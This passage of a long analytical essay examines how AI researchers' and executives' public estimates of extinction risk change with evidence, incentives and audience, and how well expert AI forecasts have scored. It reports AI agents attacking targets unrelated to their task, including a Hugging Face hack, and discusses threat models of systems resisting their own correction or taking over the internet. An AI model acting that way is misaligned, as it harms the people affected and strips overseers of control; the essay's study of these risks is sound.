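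The mathematics is strong evidence about capability but, like the events that moved Hinton, little evidence about motives. The incidents are directly relevant to the danger he describes. He also told Patel that weak security at AI companies would make it hard to slow down safely, because others could steal the systems. Constantin adds, quoting Christiano, that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This evidence is relevant to whether anyone could respond in time.

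He published the September warning on the day he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit, where he sits on the safety committee. A high risk estimate makes that role look more important. But he also wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and two months later he called for a halt to work on better training algorithms. Neither statement would obviously please OpenAI. He says he owns no OpenAI shares, and he lost some goodwill by joining the board, as one fellow safety researcher resigned from a research community over it. His incentives conflicted, and none of them clearly explains the warning.

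### Three researchers who hardly moved

In the 1995 first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded. By 2014 he had settled on the worry that machines would take requests too literally, which ESPAI later summarized for its respondents. Such a machine needn't be conscious or malicious, and he compared the problem to King Midas's wish for a golden touch. He made this argument before the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds existed, and he has continued to make it.

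Stuart Russell rarely attaches a probability or a date to his argument about AI risk. In *Human Compatible*, he asks whether people would ignore an asteroid on course to hit the Earth decades from now. His position is stable because it doesn't depend on a specific forecast, so a faster or slower year of AI progress hardly affects it. For the same reason, it is hard to prove wrong, and forecasters learn little about next year from hearing it again.

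Russell's incentives favour consistency. He has kept the same university job throughout, but in 2016 he founded a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. He voiced his concern about AI risk before he had the money, which suggests that the funding didn't create it, though it may now be harder for him to drop.

LeCun has held the opposite view just as consistently. In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said that people have that desire because of evolution, and that nobody has any reason to build it into a machine. In his exchange with Russell a few weeks later, LeCun said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people would correct bad goals as they noticed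 them. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous".

LeCun and Russell both think a badly specified goal would cause trouble, but they disagree about whether engineers could correct it in time. LeCun expects engineers to notice the mistakes while they are still small, whereas Russell worries about a system capable enough to prevent its own correction.

In 2023 LeCun was still talking about human-level AI in terms of decades, but by October 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade" and that this was no different from what OpenAI's chief executive was predicting. A similar revision was enough to make Hinton see a distant problem as urgent, but it made little difference to LeCun's level of concern, because he doesn't think machines smarter than people would be hard to control.

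For most of this period he worked for Facebook, later Meta, which gave away its models and had a lot to lose from rules based on fear of extinction. His views don't seem to have shifted since he left at the end of 2025, which suggests that his employer had not been restraining what he said. He was plainly willing to upset Meta by January 2026, when he criticised its handling of its latest models to the *Financial Times*, but he still described large language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. That is one of his main reasons for thinking warnings about current systems are overblown.

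This natural experiment is imperfect because LeCun still had an incentive to hold the same view after he left. He left to found a company that is building an alternative to language models, and its investors are betting that he is right about them. The interview also came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which are a harder test of the claim that language models lead nowhere.

Ng made his remark about Mars in March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He thought killer robots might exist in the far future but that there was nothing useful to do about them yet, and he was more concerned about job losses. In June 2023, after the statement on extinction, he spoke to Hinton and others to understand the opposing view, but he still had no concrete account of how AI would kill everyone. That October he told the *Australian Financial Review* that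 some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models.

In December 2023 he also described a test in which he gave GPT-4 a fake function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that humans were the main cause. He tried many versions of the prompt, and the model never called the function.

Ng deserves some credit for looking for evidence that might have changed his mind, which few people on either side do. His test shows that a 2023 model would not follow one crude route to disaster. The test provides little evidence about the systems that worry Russell and Christiano, which are far more capable and trained to pursue goals over long periods. Ng invests in AI start-ups and teaches AI courses, so his accusation about commercial motives could also be made against him.

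All three of these researchers had access to the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. A big event seems to change the minds of people who had thought the danger was far away but already accepted the rest of the argument. It has much less effect on people who were already worried or who reject a different step of the argument.

### When the arguments change but the conclusion stays

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, recalled that around 2017 people in the AI safety community tended to expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. By 2020, he said, they were less confident of both and worried about a more varied set of dangers. Most of them still thought AI risk deserved a very high priority, but their arguments for it had changed.

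When a researcher stays worried about a risk but keeps changing the argument for it, outsiders should be somewhat suspicious. If a belief rests on one argument and that argument fails, the researcher should become less confident until they find another good one. If they always find a replacement in time, they may be choosing arguments to fit the conclusion. But several independent arguments can also support the same worry, just as a doctor who blames a patient's weight loss first on one disease and then on another can be right both times that the patient is ill.

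Garfinkel doubted that new evidence explained the shift. He pointed out that many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been made more than a decade earlier, and some had been. He wasn't sure what had gone wrong, and he admitted that he only vaguely remembered the period, including his own views at the time.

Another researcher from that time disagreed with much of this. He said that most of the people he knew in 2017 still held roughly the same views in 2020, and that younger researchers with different opinions had joined and become prominent. That would mean the shift came largely from new people joining rather than from individuals changing their minds. He thought these newcomers favoured a different approach because they had trained in machine learning. Rohin Shah, one of those he named, replied that several of them had not, and that they had moved into machine learning because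 they already disagreed with the older approach. Settling the question would require dated statements from individuals.

Christiano is a partial example of Garfinkel's pattern. In 2018 he argued that AI would transform the economy gradually compared with the sudden leap others expected. In 2026 he warned mainly of an intelligence explosion that could take six months. He hasn't contradicted himself, because his earlier forecast allowed for very fast growth later, but his emphasis has changed much more than his estimate of the overall risk.

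OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. *MIT Technology Review* then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. According to the extract in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but they remained deeply concerned. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

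A later arrival date lowers the chance of catastrophe by a given year but needn't change the long-run estimate, as with ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes. That is a possible reply to critics who might say no evidence could change this belief. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly told the magazine that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be a huge deal, so a small delay hardly affects how many people should be working on the problem.

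To be consistent, anyone who treats fast progress as a reason for greater urgency must also treat slow progress as a reason for slightly less.

The 20 people's statements that their timelines had lengthened are more believable than their statements that they were still concerned. White House officials were then using GPT-5 to argue that warnings of imminent AGI had been wrong, and admitting to a delay helped that argument. Restating their concern did not risk their colleagues' disapproval. Within a year, at least Hinton and Christiano had shortened their timelines again, and by September 2026 both were talking about a decade or much less.

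## What the same experts say to different audiences

In September 2026, Hinton gave his estimate in answer to a television presenter, and Christiano gave his while explaining why he had taken a new job. Such settings can shape an answer. One way to tell an audience effect from a change of opinion is to compare what a person told two audiences within a few weeks, when little new evidence could have arrived.

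Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speak in public often enough to compare what they tell different audiences. Altman came to AI as an investor, not a researcher. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research before he left to co-found Anthropic. Both have far more at stake in how people see AI than a typical survey respondent does.

### Altman's blog and two Senate hearings

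Altman made his plainest statement about extinction before he ran an AI company. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody, so he put AI first because of its severity, not its probability. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, which reprints it, notes that the post predates OpenAI.

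A few months later, Altman told a technology conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Taken literally, this is a much stronger claim than the one on his blog, because it makes catastrophe more likely than not. He was probably half joking about the odds, but he seems to have been serious about the danger, because he also said that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president.

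On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted the line about the greatest threat and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said that the technology could do significant harm to the world in many ways, but he didn't mention extinction in that answer. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

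New evidence is unlikely to explain that difference. The senator had steered Altman towards jobs, whereas the sentence was only about extinction. Someone who read only the exchange about jobs could easily have concluded that Altman's main worry had changed since 2015.

Altman's statements to senators about regulation are harder to interpret. In 2023 he proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be very harmful to the US lead in AI. Blumenthal had wanted new rules, while the 2025 hearing was about winning a race with China. Altman may have changed his mind about licensing, or he may have given each committee advice it was likely to welcome. The date and the audience both changed, so the two hearings aren't enough to tell which.

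Between the hearings Altman published an optimistic essay, *The Intelligence Age*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes his remark that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. In September 2026 he quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He also told *Fortune* that regulations and standards were "not at a place" to keep advancing AI, TechRadar reported. By then he had new evidence, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July, and he also faced a newly alarmed public.

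### Amodei at a conference and in the Senate

The closest comparison for Amodei is between statements made 15 days apart. On 10 July 2023 he spoke at a business conference in Utah, where a journalist asked him about existential risk. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei sorted the dangers into three groups. The short-term dangers included bias and misinformation. In a couple of years, he said, people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were better at science and engineering. In the long term, AI systems might become too autonomous to control, with existential risk at the extreme. He advised the audience not to "freak out" about the last possibility. When the journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he said there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that things would go wrong.

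On 25 July, Amodei presented the same three groups of risks to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the senators that he most wanted to draw their attention to medium-term risks, above all the misuse of biology. Anthropic had studied this with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. He expected that systems might fill in all of them in two to three years. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and gave no probability for them.

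His two descriptions of the risks agree, so there is no sign that his view changed. He gave the conference a probability because somebody asked for one, while he was recommending policy priorities to the senators. He explained that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard for policymakers to approach, and that it might be best to address more imminent dangers first as practice.

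This is strategic framing, but he did it openly, in a document that also mentions existential risk and his signature on the extinction statement. He included less of this in shorter formats. In his opening remarks, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he named all three groups in one sentence and then spoke only about the medium term, which he said combined "imminence and severity". A journalist who heard only those remarks would have concluded that bioweapons were his top concern and might have left extinction off the list.

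Amodei's choice also suited the listeners. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities for AI legislation. Amodei presented biological attacks as a grave threat to national security. He may well have done so because he believed it, but a witness who wants a law passed also has good reason to begin with something both parties care about.

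### Amodei's essays and estimates since 2023

Amodei's later statements vary more in subject than in how dangerous he thinks AI is:

| Date | Audience | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Readers of his website | What AI could do for health, poverty and peace |
| September 2025 | An Axios event in Washington | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | Readers of his website | Risks, and limited rules until the evidence is stronger |
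| September 2026 | Readers of his website | Slowing the growth of AI capabilities |
| November 2026 | Readers of his website | A legal speed limit on AI that improves AI |

Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) answers a different question from his Senate testimony. In it, he explained that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them, and wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, just as they underestimate the benefits. An analyst who measured his concern by how much space he gave to danger would find a steep fall from 2023 to 2024 and a steep rise by January 2026, even though his concern may not have changed.

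His probabilities have been fairly steady. He gave 10 to 20% in July 2023. That October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) reported that he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) gives his September 2025 figure of 25%, along with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The three descriptions may not refer to exactly the same event, and none of them specifically means extinction. Because 25% was already the top of the earlier range, the rise is too small to support much of a conclusion.

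Amodei's requests to governments and companies have changed more clearly. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that much more significant action might eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

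This is some of the best evidence of updating in either executive's record, because Amodei wrote for the same readers both times and had said in advance what kind of evidence would change his advice. It isn't conclusive, though. The September essay came out four days after a former employee accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which gave Amodei another reason to publish.

Amodei was more open to slowing AI in 2023 than he later suggested in his September essay. There he wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But in his 2023 testimony he told senators that rigorous safety tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He could consistently have opposed a pause for its own sake while accepting delays caused by testing.

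### September 2026

The former employee was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent about three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September, US Pacific time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse the companies of faking their safety work. He thought it was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

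In his third post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He is describing an audience effect across a whole industry, but this is one person's account, and he names nobody in the post.

Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. (Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over four years away, so Hubinger was endorsing the fear with a longer deadline.) Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his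 post and several that followed over the next day:

- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give to "literal extinction", but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid every bad outcome at the current pace.
- Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".
- Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was real and not marketing.
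- Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed now. Amodei published his essay on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be needed, while Amodei wrote that his proposal "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

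Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released videos of current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

Coxon's wording varied with the setting. He told CNN that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent frightened him more than existing models did. The day after he resigned, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Within days he told the BBC that, without a slowdown, there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", TechRadar reported. These statements are compatible, but they could give readers quite different impressions of how alarmed he was.

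The posts show that some current staff at leading companies hold views they had rarely stated so bluntly to a mass audience. The views were less new than the reaction implied. Axios noted that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had all given similar numbers in public, and more than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns.

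The posts are very weak evidence of how common these views are. If the three companies together employed 5,000 researchers and engineers and only 2% agreed with Hubinger, that would still be 100 people, more than enough to fill a news article with alarmed replies. Wang's report about her peers is more useful, but people tend to know colleagues who think as they do. Marcus, who rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, made a similar point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He welcomed Coxon's thread for revealing thinking that might be common at the two companies but was "presumably not universal".

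Audience size is no better a guide to how many researchers are worried, because it measures how many people paid attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI because safety had lost out to products. Paddo attributes the larger audience to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's story, but the Hugging Face attack may have mattered as much, because it had already made the public anxious.

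### How private fears can surface all at once

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" for people misrepresenting what they want because of social pressure, and "knowledge falsification" for people misrepresenting what they believe for the same reason. The second term is closer to what Coxon described, an expert who privately fears extinction but publicly sounds relaxed. Such falsification is one cause of strategic framing, but a speaker can also choose a message for tactical reasons without feeling any pressure.

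Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody, including the people who take part. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. Imagine ten worried researchers at one company with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first researcher speaks out regardless. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so they stay silent, and outsiders see one eccentric among nine colleagues who seem content. Now suppose one of the two researchers with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and their threshold falls to 1. They join the first, which prompts the other researcher with a threshold of 2 to speak, then the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have spoken. The number of public warnings has risen from one to ten, although nobody has become more worried about AI.

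Mowshowitz, as paddo notes, called the response to Coxon a "preference cascade", and the sequence looks like one. Hubinger's reply probably made it safer for others at Anthropic to speak, since a senior colleague had already gone further than most of them would. But a cascade doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views. Some may have said the same things for years to smaller audiences, and others may have had no occasion to raise the subject until millions were discussing it.

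If the rush of warnings was a cascade, it is poor evidence that researchers became more worried in September, because they could have been worried long before then. Their earlier quiet would be equally poor evidence that they were unworried.

A cascade can also lead people to exaggerate. Once a view becomes respectable, people who don't hold it may claim to, or at least stop arguing against it. Paddo observed that nobody senior at either company publicly told Coxon he was wrong. They may all have agreed with him, or they may not have wanted to reassure an angry public while holding millions of dollars in equity.

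### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. On this view, a product that could end the world must be powerful and therefore valuable. Ng made a related charge in 2023, that large companies exaggerate the risk of extinction to obtain rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Interviewers have also put the charge to Amodei. In The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Michael Froman tells him that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing".

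Altman's 2015 essay is hard to explain this way, because OpenAI didn't exist yet. Coxon's case is also hard to explain this way. He told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too. He could have gained in other ways, such as fame. Paddo reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity, but most people with a message would do the same.

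Thomas's offer to give up his equity is weaker evidence, because nobody can accept it. Hubinger kept his job, but he said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, which would be unlikely to help sell its shares. Axios compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

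Anthropic also planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters. This is weak evidence either way, because companies selling shares list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

If the whole AI industry had agreed to use fear as a sales message, its staff should sound less worried when nobody can identify them. Field's survey gives this some support, since respondents in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. But Field mostly contacted authors at one machine-learning conference, few of whom are likely to work at Anthropic or OpenAI. The result suggests that the warnings don't represent AI companies in general, and some people in industry, such as LeCun while at Meta, have openly disagreed with them. The survey can't show that Hubinger or Nanda is insincere.

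The charge fits executives better than staff, particularly when they recommend policies. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal could have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors, as Ng's theory predicts. But he opposed compulsory approval two years later, when OpenAI was larger and had more to protect. In his testimony, Amodei called for compulsory tests of new models and tighter control over advanced chips, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. Limiting how fast every company could develop AI would also help whichever one was ahead.

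In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies copied these practices to compete for staff. He meant this as a defence of his strategy, and it is a reasonable one. But it also means that Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for worrying about safety, whether or not the worry is sincere. Quartz made a related criticism of his January essay, saying it also "reads as a positioning statement".

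A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its concern about risk than its chief executive's writing. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic would reach a dangerous level of capability after six more generations of models, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

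Parekh (2026) adds in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that sincerely feared its rivals would ask for a long delay that binds everyone and accept only a short one alone, but so would a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do much damage. The small concession is good evidence that Amodei fears falling behind, but it doesn't show that he is pretending to fear AI. In the same essay he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

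The governments of both leading AI powers also dismissed the September warnings. TechRadar reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI and that China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". Each government had its own reasons not to slow down, so its suspicion of the companies' motives is not independent evidence of what those motives were.

### Reasons to sound less worried

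Money can also push experts to understate risks. In January 2026 Amodei argued that the sums at stake tempt AI leaders to play down risks and hide warning signs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Staff face a milder version of this pressure, and researchers in the Palisade videos described companies that celebrate the people who build new models more than the people who urge caution. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which suggests that they had not always been.

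Experts also want to seem credible, especially if they hope to influence policy. Amodei told senators in 2023 that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction". In his January 2026 essay, he complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language had helped cause a backlash. Someone who thinks this way will tend to choose sober words and near-term examples, even if they privately think the risk is high. Researchers who depend on grants or on sceptical colleagues have similar reasons to be restrained.

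Experts' private and public estimates can also differ for reasons other than pressure. Hinton gave a public figure lower than his own estimate because he was taking other people's opinions into account, and he said so.

It's unclear which bias is larger overall, and it probably differs by role. An executive may gain from emphasizing danger to legislators, promise to investors and purpose to recruits. An ordinary researcher at the same company gains little from posting something frightening and could lose a job or reputation over it, so pressure to understate was probably the stronger bias for most staff before September 2026. Since then, researchers at Anthropic who say that AI could kill everyone have had senior colleagues who say the same, and a researcher who thinks the chance is 0.1% may find that harder to say in public.

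## How well expert predictions about AI have held up

Experts can sincerely believe in a danger and be wrong, so their past predictions are usually compared with what happened. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to check if it happened, and each year without it is only very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, spread evenly over the remaining years, and another puts it at 0.1%. An observer who initially thinks each is equally likely to be right should, after ten uneventful years, still give the more worried forecaster a 49% chance of being right.

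Shorter deadlines make forecasts only a little easier to judge. Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. If no such catastrophe occurs in that time, an observer who had put 50% confidence in his forecast and 50% in a forecast near zero should lower their confidence in his to 46%. Anyone who wants to judge experts sooner has to use questions that can be answered earlier, such as when AI would manage a particular task or whether a smaller harm occurred.

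### How to score a forecast

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their scores are:

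- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both groups scored far worse than a coin toss. If AI had fallen short, they would have scored 0.001 and 0.007, nearly perfect. A single question is therefore weak evidence, since even a well-calibrated person who says 2.3% should be this badly wrong about once in 43 such forecasts, so researchers average the score over many questions.

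The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. An expert who exaggerates or plays down a risk for an audience should expect a worse score, but may face no penalty for doing so in an interview or a Senate hearing.

### ESPAI's milestones

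In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The results are dates rather than probabilities for a fixed deadline, so comparing each date with what happened is simpler than computing a Brier score.

The hardest task was to take a list of famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of completing the task by 2050.

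Three years later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the six Millennium problems still open. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirmed the result. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

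A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search himself. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore fits the survey's wording better, though not perfectly, because Alpöge and a colleague had been drafting related work with OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. The forecast was about 24 years too late whichever proof counts.

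Another task was to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, which respondents expected AI to do within ten years. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and supplied 11 patches.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | What happened | Forecast too late by |
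|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done in September 2026 | About 24 years |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2045 | Mostly done in 2026 | About 19 years, if it counts |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2033 or earlier | Done in August 2025 | Up to 8 years |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents could do it by the end of 2025 | Up to 3 years |
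| Fine-tune an open language model | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents could do it by the end of 2025 | Up to 3 years |

The second row is the most debatable. In August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once two months later. That seems routine enough, but the survey also required AI to come up with the theorems, and the best-known results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked.

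Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task might therefore have counted as feasible up to a year before a lab finished it, which would make some of the errors slightly larger.

The table also makes the respondents look less accurate than they were. A task with a forecast date after 2026 can appear in it only if it arrived early, because nobody can yet show that the forecast was too optimistic. For example, the forecast date for a robot that can wire a new house is about 2040.

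Older forecasts erred in the other direction, expecting some abilities too early. In 2016, respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but no machine could do so by 2022. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023, and three had earlier ones. Some researchers made these later forecasts only months before ChatGPT came out.

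The 2023 respondents did worst at judging which tasks would be hard for AI. They expected AI to build a payment website at least 22 years before it solved a Millennium Prize problem, but it did both within about a year of each other. Superforecaster Dan Mayland discusses this problem in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and tries to correct for the assumption that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines.

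### Newer and shorter forecasts

By 2025 experts were predicting earlier dates than before, but still not early enough. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Mayland gave 40%, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had suggested that a solution might be only a year and a half away.

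Williams reports that even in 2026, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If the Riemann proof counts immediately, that forecast scores 0.81.

An AI solution may not count immediately, which shows a limit of scoring forecasts. The panel's 2025 question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly get a near-perfect score, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. His score will reflect careful reading of the rules, which is a forecasting skill but a different one from foreseeing what AI can do.

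Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with the best scores AI reached on several benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

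The same forecasters were less accurate about how people would respond to AI. They underestimated AI revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would be with the public, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They had volunteered to take a forecasting survey, so they may have followed AI more closely than a typical researcher.

### Specialists and superforecasters

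The tournament of 2022 offers a fairer test than the ESPAI milestones because its deadlines have passed, whether or not the events happened. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had scored 38 of its 172 questions. These were the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
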